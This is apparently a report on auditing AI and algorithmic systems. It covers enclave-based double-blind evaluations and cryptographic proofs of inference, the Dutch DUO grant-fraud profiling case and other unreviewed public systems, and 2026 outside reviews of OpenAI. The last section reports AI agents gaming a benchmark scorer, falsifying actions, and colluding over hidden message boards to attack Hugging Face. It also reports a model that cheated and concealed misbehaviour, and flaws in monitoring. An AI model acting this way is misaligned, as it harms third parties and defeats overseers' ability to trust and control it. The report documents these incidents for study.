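An attacker who obtained a chip's secret keys could sign attestations for software the chip had never loaded. A reviewer might then send confidential letters to an ordinary computer and receive an invented score with a valid signature. The review would lose both its secrecy and its proof that the test took place. If nobody knew when the keys had leaked, earlier results would also be in doubt. Researchers have broken into older enclaves in several ways, including disturbing the chip while it was working and inferring secrets from traces such as timing.

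Faults in the surrounding software can be just as damaging. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of enclaves that Meta built to run AI on encrypted WhatsApp messages. Before the launch, Trail of Bits found several vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy of the messages, and Meta has since fixed them all. Enclaves used in AI audits therefore need independent reviews of their own, and attackers could exploit anything the attestation doesn't cover.

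### The two trials of PySyft

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, develops PySyft, software that manages the requests and approvals in an enclave audit. It tested PySyft in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 processor in Microsoft's cloud.

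With everyone on the same call, the partners needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the test and run it. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but neither had risked anything confidential, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues noted that PySyft had still been tested this way only on small systems not in production.

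That changed on 27 August 2026, when Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model. It again ran on an H100, but in Google's cloud. AVERI, the institute behind the four assurance levels, tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The benchmark organisation MLCommons had held these prompts in reserve and never shown them to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own confidential prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

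The testers still had to trust Google more than the design intends. Trask and colleagues explain that the model relied on proprietary functions that were too hard to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or restrict it to the approved list. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact build of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. Google was therefore the model's owner, the cloud company and part of the verification process. This set-up protects well against test prompts accidentally entering training data, but much less well against a developer that wants to cheat.

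The accounts of the trial come from its participants, and the technical report gives no safety scores, so the trial provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini. Testing larger models will require many connected processors, and the timing of messages between them could reveal information about the model.

### White-box tools and training data

Enclaves can also give reviewers more than black-box access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would let reviewers measure what happens inside a model without seeing its weights, with controls on everything that leaves the enclave.

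Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried something similar on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the test, which used their company's enclave service, in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. The enclave made the model about 7% slower in ordinary use and 33% slower when reviewers recorded its activations. Recording prevents the processor from replaying long sequences of stored instructions, so directing each step takes far more encrypted messages.

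The recording tools slow a model down much more than the enclave does. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's most detailed timings, a run took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 seconds with the tools and 2.168 seconds with both the tools and the enclave. That slowdown is acceptable for a review, which needs to examine only a sample of letters, but it is probably too great for daily service.

Reviewers can search training data under similar controls. EleutherAI, a research organisation, worked with OpenMined to let outsiders use PySyft to investigate a language model's private training dataset. This may be the more valuable use, since access to training data seemed to matter most in the experiment with four audit teams.

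### Commitments and a worked example

An enclave audit shows how one set of weights performed, but the hospital also needs to know that its clerks are using those same weights. The developer can help by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. The simplest commitment is a hash of the weights, which the enclave can compute during the review and the reviewer can print in the report.

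A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, but not that the developer's servers are using that file. The developer can show this by running the model in an enclave every day, so that the attestation covers the weights that produce each answer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes this kind of check. Auditors would publish their attested results in a public register, and users could verify that they were talking to the audited model. None of the nine developers on the Silent Updates Scorecard offered such a link between the evaluated model and the one in service. An enclave needn't slow the service much. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found that an H100 enclave added less than 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter model on long inputs.

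Zero-knowledge proofs make the same connection without special hardware. They show that a statement about secret numbers is true without revealing the numbers. Suppose a tiny referral model counts how often a letter mentions chest pain (*x*₁) and breathlessness (*x*₂), then computes an urgency score:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

The developer keeps the weights secret. They are *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 2. To commit to them, it picks a random number *r* for each weight and publishes the remainder when 2^*w* × 3^*r* is divided by 23. With *r*₁ = 4 and *r*₂ = 5, the commitments are

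- *C*₁ = 2^3 × 3^4 = 648, which leaves a remainder of 4
- *C*₂ = 2^2 × 3^5 = 972, which leaves a remainder of 6

Now the reviewer sends a letter that mentions chest pain once and breathlessness twice. The developer replies that the score is 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and adds the matching combination of its random numbers, *R* = 4 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 14. The reviewer makes two calculations:

- from the commitments, *C*₁^1 × *C*₂^2 = 4 × 36 = 144, which leaves a remainder of 6
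- from the reply, 2^7 × 3^14, which also leaves a remainder of 6

The results agree because multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the commitments combine in the same way as the weights. The reviewer now knows that the committed weights give this letter a score of 7, but doesn't know the weights.

With numbers this small, the developer could cheat by claiming a score of 8 and finding by trial and error that *R* = 7 passes the check. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a false *R*. The scores can also reveal the weights, since a second letter with different proportions would let the reviewer solve for both weights. A full proof can avoid this by hiding the individual scores too and revealing only a total, such as 1,488 of 1,600 letters.

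Language models are much harder to handle because they have billions of weights and many steps other than adding and multiplying. Proof systems commonly use lookup tables for those steps. They also need exact whole-number arithmetic, because a model's usual decimal calculations can give slightly different results on different machines. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer's computation separately, so many computers can share the work.

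### What a proof costs

The resources needed for cryptographic proofs of inference have fallen quickly. The figures below for zkLLM, an older system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The figures for the other two systems come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. Anthropic developed FlashProve.

| System | Model size | Amount of text | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
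|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which 16 billion are active per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Solberg ran Sable on a single graphics processor and puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. If the referral model were the same size as the one Solberg tested, and each letter with its prompt and guidelines came to 4,096 tokens, proofs for all 1,600 test letters would cost about $102 and take 41 hours. The hospital handles about 7,500 letters a year, so proving every grade would cost about $480 a year.

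That is surprisingly cheap, but Sable wouldn't suit a developer that wants to keep its weights secret. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose the weights. The hospital would reach that number in under three years. FlashProve avoids this leak. By default, it proves only one token of an answer, which could be enough for a system that replies "urgent" or "routine". For a service with millions of long conversations a day, either system would take far too much computing time, since a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer.

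Sable also proves the behaviour of a whole-number version of the model. For one model, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests, the whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A 1.7-point gap could matter to the hospital's board, which is trying to distinguish 93% from 95%. The clerks would therefore have to use the version whose behaviour the developer proves.

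Creating the commitment also takes time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters for models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 32-billion-parameter model would take a little over an hour, and the developer would have to create a new commitment for every new version.

Methods that need less computation check less of the calculation. The system in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* records a commitment to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then checks a path through the network. The proof includes the weights along that path, so the method as described is better suited to open models.

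### The right questions

An attestation or a proof can show which model the reviewer tested and that the test ran as described, but not that the test was a good one. Suppose all 1,600 test letters were typed, while a fifth of the hospital's real letters are handwritten. The enclave could correctly attest to a score of 96% even if the system missed half of the handwritten ones. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to make sure that a test measures what it claims to measure and reflects real conditions, which no cryptographic method can do for them.

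The enclave also doesn't check what either side puts into it. If the consultants graded the letters carelessly, the score will be wrong. Without a commitment linking the tested model to the deployed one, the developer could supply a model that it doesn't use for customers, and the score would be accurate only for that model. If only the model runs in the enclave, the test leaves out the hospital's scanner, database and clerks.

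Secrecy can make a bad test harder to notice. In an ordinary review, the developer can look at disputed letters and point out, for example, that 40 of them went through during an outage. In a double-blind test, the developer never sees the letters, so it can't correct such mistakes. A second reviewer, whom both sides accept, could check a random sample of the letters and grades.

### Repeating a review

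On-site reviews cost nearly as much the second time, because people have to travel, read and interview again. Enclave audits could become much cheaper to repeat, because the developer never sees the letters and the reviewer can reuse them on every new version without worrying that the developer has trained on them. A change in the score then reflects a change in the model, although the reviewer still needs recent letters to find out whether the patients have changed.

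Getting people to agree takes the most effort, as the 2024 trial showed. Trask and colleagues also consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, and hope that people will eventually be able to check an enclave as easily as they check for the padlock in a web browser. Until then, the hospital could ask for a standing approval in its contract, which would allow the same code to test any new version and release the same totals. If the developer changed the code that runs the model, the reviewer would have to approve that code again. Shared standards would also save time, and NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on research that will inform voluntary standards.

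Commitments are the easiest to check. If the developer serves the model from an enclave, the hospital's software can compare the model's hash with the one in the audit report every day. It can do the same with hashes of the hospital's own prompt and guidelines. A mismatch shows only that something has changed, but it can trigger an automatic rerun of the test letters, so the board would know within a day whether the new version still caught 93% of urgent cases. Someone would still have to visit to find out whether the evening shift was leaving those cases until morning.

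## Public systems that ran for years without outside review

Some systems go unexamined even though they have few secrets that would need enclaves or proofs to protect. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, used a simple formula to help choose which students to check for grant fraud. The criteria had been public since 2012, as Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) notes, yet no outside expert validated them. The formula followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data, according to the Dutch education ministry (Ministerie van OCW, 2024), so it wasn't AI. But investigators have documented the case unusually well, and a more complex system could also go years without outside validation.

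### How DUO chose students to visit

Dutch students who live away from home can receive a larger grant, and before 2015 the difference was up to about €2,000 a year. Some students claimed it while living with their parents. After press reports about this in 2009, the ministry and DUO developed a way to find them:

1. A formula gave every recipient a risk score. Younger students, students on vocational courses and students registered close to their parents' address scored higher.
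2. DUO staff worked down the list and decided whom to visit. Their instructions ruled out student houses, for example, and pointed them towards students registered with relatives.
3. Contractors visited the address and wrote a report.
4. DUO staff decided whether the student really lived there. If not, DUO reclaimed the extra money and could add a fine of up to half that amount, or the full amount for a second offence.

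Official figures for the number of students selected or visited range from about 24,000 to 26,800, partly because they cover slightly different periods.

PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a review that the ministry commissioned, found no formal validation of this process by anyone inside or outside the agency. The designers had drawn up the risk profile in a workshop with investigators, tried it on about 80 addresses, and asked themselves whether it seemed sensible. Until 2017, DUO sent the ministry a yearly report, but it was mainly about costs and money recovered. DUO could have tested its criteria against random samples of students it had checked in 2014 and 2017 to estimate how common misuse was. But PwC found that the staff who selected students didn't know what these samples implied about their method.

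### What stood in the reviewers' way

DUO didn't record students' ethnic origin, so it couldn't use origin in the formula or see whether the process affected some groups more than others. Outside reviewers lacked the data too, so PwC substituted the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen*, which DUO commissioned from the foundation Algorithm Audit, could not answer the question. Statistics Netherlands supplied figures on students' origins in May 2024, but only for groups of more than ten people.

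*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an open-source tool that partly avoids this obstacle by looking for unusual patterns of outcomes without users specifying which groups to compare. The tool's results for DUO agreed with those based on the official figures. The paper presents such results as a starting point for human experts, who still have to judge whether a difference amounts to discrimination.

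DUO had lost part of the reasoning behind its formula. Some of the original analyses had passed the end of their archive period, and two former ministry officials who had worked on the plan refused to take part in PwC's review. However, PwC cites a finding by the government's audit service that DUO had not deleted or anonymised any of the students' personal data from these checks since 2011.

### What the late reviews found

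In June 2023, journalists became the first outsiders to publish evidence of a problem. They reported that lawyers who defended students against DUO had found that 367 of their 376 clients had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer may not be typical of those DUO checked, so the count was a reason to investigate but couldn't settle whether there was a problem.

PwC then conducted 52 interviews and studied about 3,500 documents, but it accepted the information it received without verifying it. Its client was also the ministry that had led the development of the formula. The review's critical findings are therefore more convincing than a clean report would have been.

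To test for bias, PwC applied a rule that US government bodies have used since 1978. Under this rule, selection affects a minority disproportionately if the majority group's chance of being selected is less than 80% of the minority group's. In 2017, DUO staff chose 36% of the students they considered for a home visit. Students from neighbourhoods where at least 40% of residents had a migration background made up 40% of those chosen and 31% of those not chosen. These figures imply that a student's chance of selection was about 42% in such neighbourhoods and 33% elsewhere. The ratio is 78%, just below the limit.

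The difference looked much larger once data on students' origins became available. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compared students of Dutch origin with students who had a non-European migration background, mainly using records from 2014.

| Step | Students with a non-European background, compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| Formula rated the student high risk | 2.0 times as often |
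| Staff chose the student for a home visit | 6.2 times as often |
| Staff chose the student after a high-risk rating | 5.5 times as often |
| Staff chose the student after a low-risk rating | 1.8 times as often |
| Student received a visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times as often |

A reviewer who tested only the formula would have missed most of the difference, because manual selection greatly increased it. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials acted out of prejudice. The instructions alone could have caused the increase. For example, DUO exempted student houses from visits, and students without a migration background are overrepresented in those houses.

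The reviews also found points in DUO's favour. Algorithm Audit reports that DUO established misuse in 38.9% of its targeted checks in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, compared with 3.6% and 3.8% in the random samples of 2014 and 2017. Targeted checks therefore found misuse about ten times as often. Objections succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin.

These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that two of the formula's three criteria, age and type of education, had too little statistical support. Much of the success may be because the third criterion, distance from parents, did predict misuse at some distances, and because staff looked up further details before sending anyone to a student's home. Some of the findings of misuse may also have been wrong, since minutes from 2013 mention "a certain prejudice" in the contractors' reports.

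The figures also do not show that misuse was more common among students with a migration background. Suppose 4% of students misuse the grant in each of two groups of 10,000. If an agency visits 100 randomly chosen students from one group and 620 from the other, it will find about 4 cases in the first and 25 in the second. Anyone who looked only at proven cases would conclude that the second group cheated six times as often. The random samples could have avoided this distortion, but together they included only about 25 cases of misuse, too few to compare groups reliably.

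The same small number limits how much can be concluded from PwC's finding that the formula missed 74% of the students in the samples who had misused the grant. If the true figure is close to that, DUO was visiting too many honest students and missing most of the misuse.

### What DUO had believed

After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, DUO checked in 2019 whether its own formula discriminated directly and correctly concluded that it did not. Algorithm Audit found no sign that DUO had considered indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a particular group. When the journalists published their findings in 2023, DUO again replied that the algorithm didn't use ethnicity or nationality, according to Ministerie van OCW (2023). This was true, but it didn't address the journalists' point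 about the formula's effects.

DUO had also received warnings. In February 2010, before the system started, a steering group's papers recorded that the selection mostly picked vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch. A handover document from early June 2010 included a sentence noting that misuse seemed more common among minority groups, but the sentence was missing from the version circulated three weeks later. In 2022, DUO told the minister that it saw no evidence of a problem, but that it found it difficult to judge itself and a third party should investigate. PwC found no evidence that anyone arranged such an investigation.

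Accounts differ on whether outsiders warned DUO. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned it about bias in the published criteria. But Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reports that two lawyers and a student had told the agency of their suspicions. DUO had previously claimed that it never received such warnings. Erasmus Magazine's account is more plausible, because a manual search of the objections DUO had received over eleven years also found two that raised profiling or the selection method. DUO handled objections on paper and rarely looked for patterns in them, so the small number of known complaints was weak evidence that the selection was fair.

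### Ten thousand reversed decisions

The minister stopped the risk-based checks in June 2023, and DUO switched to visiting students at random. In March 2024, the government acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised. The Dutch data protection authority later reached the same conclusion and, according to the trade publication Computable, found no objective justification for the criteria.

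That October, a court ruled in one student's case that DUO could not use evidence from a home visit, because it had selected the student through a discriminatory process. The education ministry expected other courts to agree, and in November it announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023 (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). The reversals affect about 10,000 students and cost more than €47 million, excluding administrative costs.

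Some of these students really had been living with their parents. The minister called it undesirable to compensate them but saw no way to separate them from the rest. DUO had no other evidence for its decisions, and a home visit in 2026 cannot show where a student lived in 2014.

In April 2026, the Dutch education ministry added an offer of damages (Ministerie van OCW, 2026). About 12,000 students who were visited but not penalised can receive €500 each, and the 10,000 who were penalised can receive €2,000 plus interest or apply for an individual assessment. The expected cost is €80 million, about half of it for administration, and the work should continue until 2030. Up to 4,000 people who were visited during trials between 2009 and 2012 can also claim, but they have to come forward themselves because DUO doesn't have a precise record of who they are.

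An earlier review would have limited the damage. DUO made just under 4,000 visits a year from 2012 to 2015 and about 1,500 a year after that. If someone had examined the process at the end of 2013 and DUO had corrected it, about two thirds of the visits would have come after the correction.

### Sweden, Wisconsin and the British Post Office

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency introduced a machine-learning model in 2013 to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud, including claims from parents who stay home with a sick child. Unlike DUO, it refused to disclose how the model worked, saying that fraudsters could exploit the information. The state inspectorate for social insurance examined the selection and in 2018, five years after the model was introduced, questioned whether the agency was treating claimants equally. The agency disputed the analysis and continued to use the model. In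 2024, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed data from the inspectorate and found that the model disproportionately selected women and people with a foreign background, a low income or no degree. The agency maintained that it complied with the law, while Amnesty International called for it to stop using the system.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System has estimated since 2012 how likely pupils are to finish school on time. Pupils' records are confidential, so outsiders needed the state's cooperation to study the system in detail. In 2023, Juan Perdomo and colleagues published a study of almost a decade of data. They found that the system ranked pupils accurately by risk, but they found little evidence that it had helped more pupils to graduate. Schools could also have identified most of the pupils who needed help from the graduation rates of individual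 schools and districts. The same year, the news organisation The Markup reported that the state's own analysis in 2021 had found more false alarms for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white ones. State officials replied that the scores reflected inequalities in society. Schools had relied on the system for a decade without anyone testing the assumption that accurate warnings would lead to better results.

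Horizon, the British Post Office's conventional, non-AI accounting software, calculated how much money each branch should hold. From 1999, the Post Office treated shortfalls as debts or theft by the people who ran the branches, and courts convicted hundreds of them. The Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable, and defendants had little access to the records that could have shown otherwise. In 2012, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight, whose 2013 interim report found no system-wide fault but described defects that had affected 76 branches. The High Court had more evidence in 2019, including expert evidence and the supplier's internal error logs. The judge ruled that the original version was "not remotely robust", although he considered the version in use since 2017 relatively robust. In 2024, Parliament overturned the convictions as a group, and ministers accepted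 that this would probably clear some guilty people too.

### When the faults began

The length of an audit gap doesn't show when a fault began. DUO never changed its three criteria, and the February 2010 warning came before the system was fully introduced, so the bias was there from the beginning. The case is therefore not an example of a good system that deteriorated.

| System | In use from | Detailed outside findings | When the main faults arose |
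|---|---|---|---|
| DUO's selection process | 2012 | 2024 | Before launch |
| Swedish fraud model | 2013 | 2018 and 2024 | Unclear, because a late sample can't date them |
| Wisconsin's warning system | 2012 | 2023 | Unclear for the false alarms; its benefit was unproven from the start |
| Horizon | 1999 | 2013 and 2019 | Some within a year or so, others after a major replacement in 2010 |

Horizon is the clearest case of faults arising during the gap. The Post Office replaced much of the software in 2010, and the new version introduced errors of its own. A thorough review in 2001 might have caught the early defects, but it couldn't have found the later ones. At DUO, by contrast, one good review before launch could have prevented most of the harm.

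Even so, DUO's circumstances changed. From 2015, new students at universities and colleges no longer received a larger grant for living away from home, so the formula was increasingly applied to vocational students, and the points for type of education probably distinguished less between them. Standards also changed. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published a framework for judging risk profiles, and Algorithm Audit chose to measure DUO's process against the standards of 2023. It warned that this test would be too strict for assigning blame, though it was right for deciding whether to use the process again. A late reviewer should therefore state which standard applies to each finding, or readers may think an organisation failed to meet a standard that did not exist at the time.

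### The systems nobody writes about

These four cases can't show how often unreviewed systems are faulty, because they became known mainly through complaints, lawsuits or press investigations. Suppose 100 public systems have run for ten years without review, and 10 of them have serious faults. If journalists write about 8 of those 10 and only 2 of the 90 sound ones, then 80% of the published cases will involve serious faults, although only 10% of all the systems have them.

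Reviewers who choose systems without waiting for a scandal would give a better estimate of how common weak controls are. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies, and three met all its basic requirements. The other six fell short on points such as privacy, security or checks for bias, which doesn't mean that each of them had harmed anyone. The sample was small, and the court chose the algorithms for their effect on citizens and businesses, not for how long they had gone without an audit. The results still suggest that sound systems and weak controls are both common enough that a reviewer shouldn't assume either in advance.

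### Trust before and after

Before the reviews, officials and politicians trusted DUO's process with little reason. Parliament had seen the criteria and agreed to the process again when the government brought back a basic grant for all students in 2023. More than two thirds of the students selected for follow-up turned out to have done nothing wrong, and this share barely changed in eleven years. But DUO reported to the ministry that it was converting fewer and fewer grants to the lower rate, and took this as a sign that the formula needed no changes.

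DUO had penalised some students correctly, but its process had tainted the evidence against them too, so people had reason to distrust even those decisions. The agency also gave up a selection method that was biased but found much more misuse than random visits. The minister doesn't regard random checks as a long-term solution and wants a new risk-based method that is properly validated and regularly evaluated.

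The students' trust may take longer to recover. The ministry and DUO invited about 5,000 of those they had checked to discuss their experiences, and 83 came. Some said they had felt defenceless in one of their first dealings with the state. Students have also questioned whether DUO can judge their claims for damages objectively. The ministry has left the claims with DUO because DUO is already reversing the penalties and can do both jobs together. It has also set aside €4 million for independent legal help.

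## Outside reviews of frontier AI companies in 2026

DUO's selection process ran for more than a decade before outsiders examined it in detail. In July 2026, outside reviewers reached one of the leading AI companies within three weeks of a serious incident. But the company had invited them, and it decided what they could examine and which confidential details they could publish. Two of the three reviewers worked for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. The third worked for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

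### Six days at OpenAI

That July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but many of them found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they learned about this in six days at OpenAI's offices. Their agreement with the company covered seven questions:

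1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
2. What prompts and instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its own investigation and repairs were adequate. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement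 with four firms*. The review can't help settle that allegation because the agreement also left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

The reviewers received better records as their work went on. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, so the reviewers couldn't use them to tell how many agents had stayed out of it. After the reviewers pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for agents that used the main message board. The reviewers already had some of these. They also received 1.2 million entries from the board, which together formed more than 70,000 messages and files.

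To check for missing transcripts, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the board's traffic. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, since by the rule of three, even finding the agent behind every message is compatible with 3% of the traffic coming from agents missing from the data.

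The reviewers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but not fetch it themselves. They also couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents; OpenAI said it had deactivated that model. According to The Decoder, METR would want a full investigation to include running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour, and searching the training data for similar incidents.

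METR took no payment from OpenAI. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the records.

The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning suggested that their main aim was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many had received tasks that were impossible as set and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained actions the agents had falsified. The reviewers found only small, obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler cases. Any later audit of such agents will therefore have to check the company's logs before relying on them.

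The review's main weakness comes from the volume of material. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at an average of one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to finish all 1,300. The reviewers had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and checked what they could of the agents' work. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. About 5% of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers didn't notice the model lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have.

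OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the reviewers' private report had over 100. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cases the text mentions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the reviewers changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but the report's figures are more trustworthy than its tone.

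On the same day, OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which also attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model. The two accounts don't independently confirm each other, because the reviewers relied on OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew partly on the reviewers' findings.

### One review before a release

METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In June, OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and to a version without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about its practices. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR says the staff checked only for confidential details and that METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any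 conclusion that relied on non-public information, so METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied.

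METR was also somewhat reassured by the faults that OpenAI had reported to it, such as concealing misbehaviour. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught these, it would probably catch worse. Later evidence weakens that argument. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI later disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. In October, METR announced that one of its own people and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had warned in June that a review before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

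| | Review before release, June | Incident review, August |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | The model's answers and reasoning; OpenAI's statements | Records of what agents had done; talks with nine researchers |
| New experiments on the main model | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's control of the text | Approval of the whole summary | Removal of non-public information |
| Could establish | Roughly what the model could do, and that it often cheated | How agents had behaved during one incident |
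| Could not establish | Whether OpenAI's monitoring missed anything serious | How common such incidents were, or whether OpenAI had fixed the causes |

A pre-release review can also be out of date by the time the model is released. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, and found a general way around them after six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, so its evidence described safeguards that customers never used.

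### The September promises

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work within a company and have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would do the same (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

On 29 September, President Trump presented a voluntary accord at the White House. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The accord calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC adds that nobody had settled who would fund these reviewers, how much they could see or whom they would report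 to. A company could therefore meet this commitment with a review at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face review. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had cited his communication with METR without giving details, and that talking to METR was his job. He suspected the real cause was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied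 sharing any company secrets.

OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that an investigation confirmed all three researchers had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It did not identify the information in these statements, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

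The dispute can weaken future reviews even if OpenAI's account is correct. Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how it had assembled the data, and employees who fear for their jobs will explain less. Balesni said former colleagues were already afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside assessors and was finalising their contracts.

### Who had moved in by late November

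Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture doesn't meet the standard set out in an earlier open letter, in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded reviewers shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

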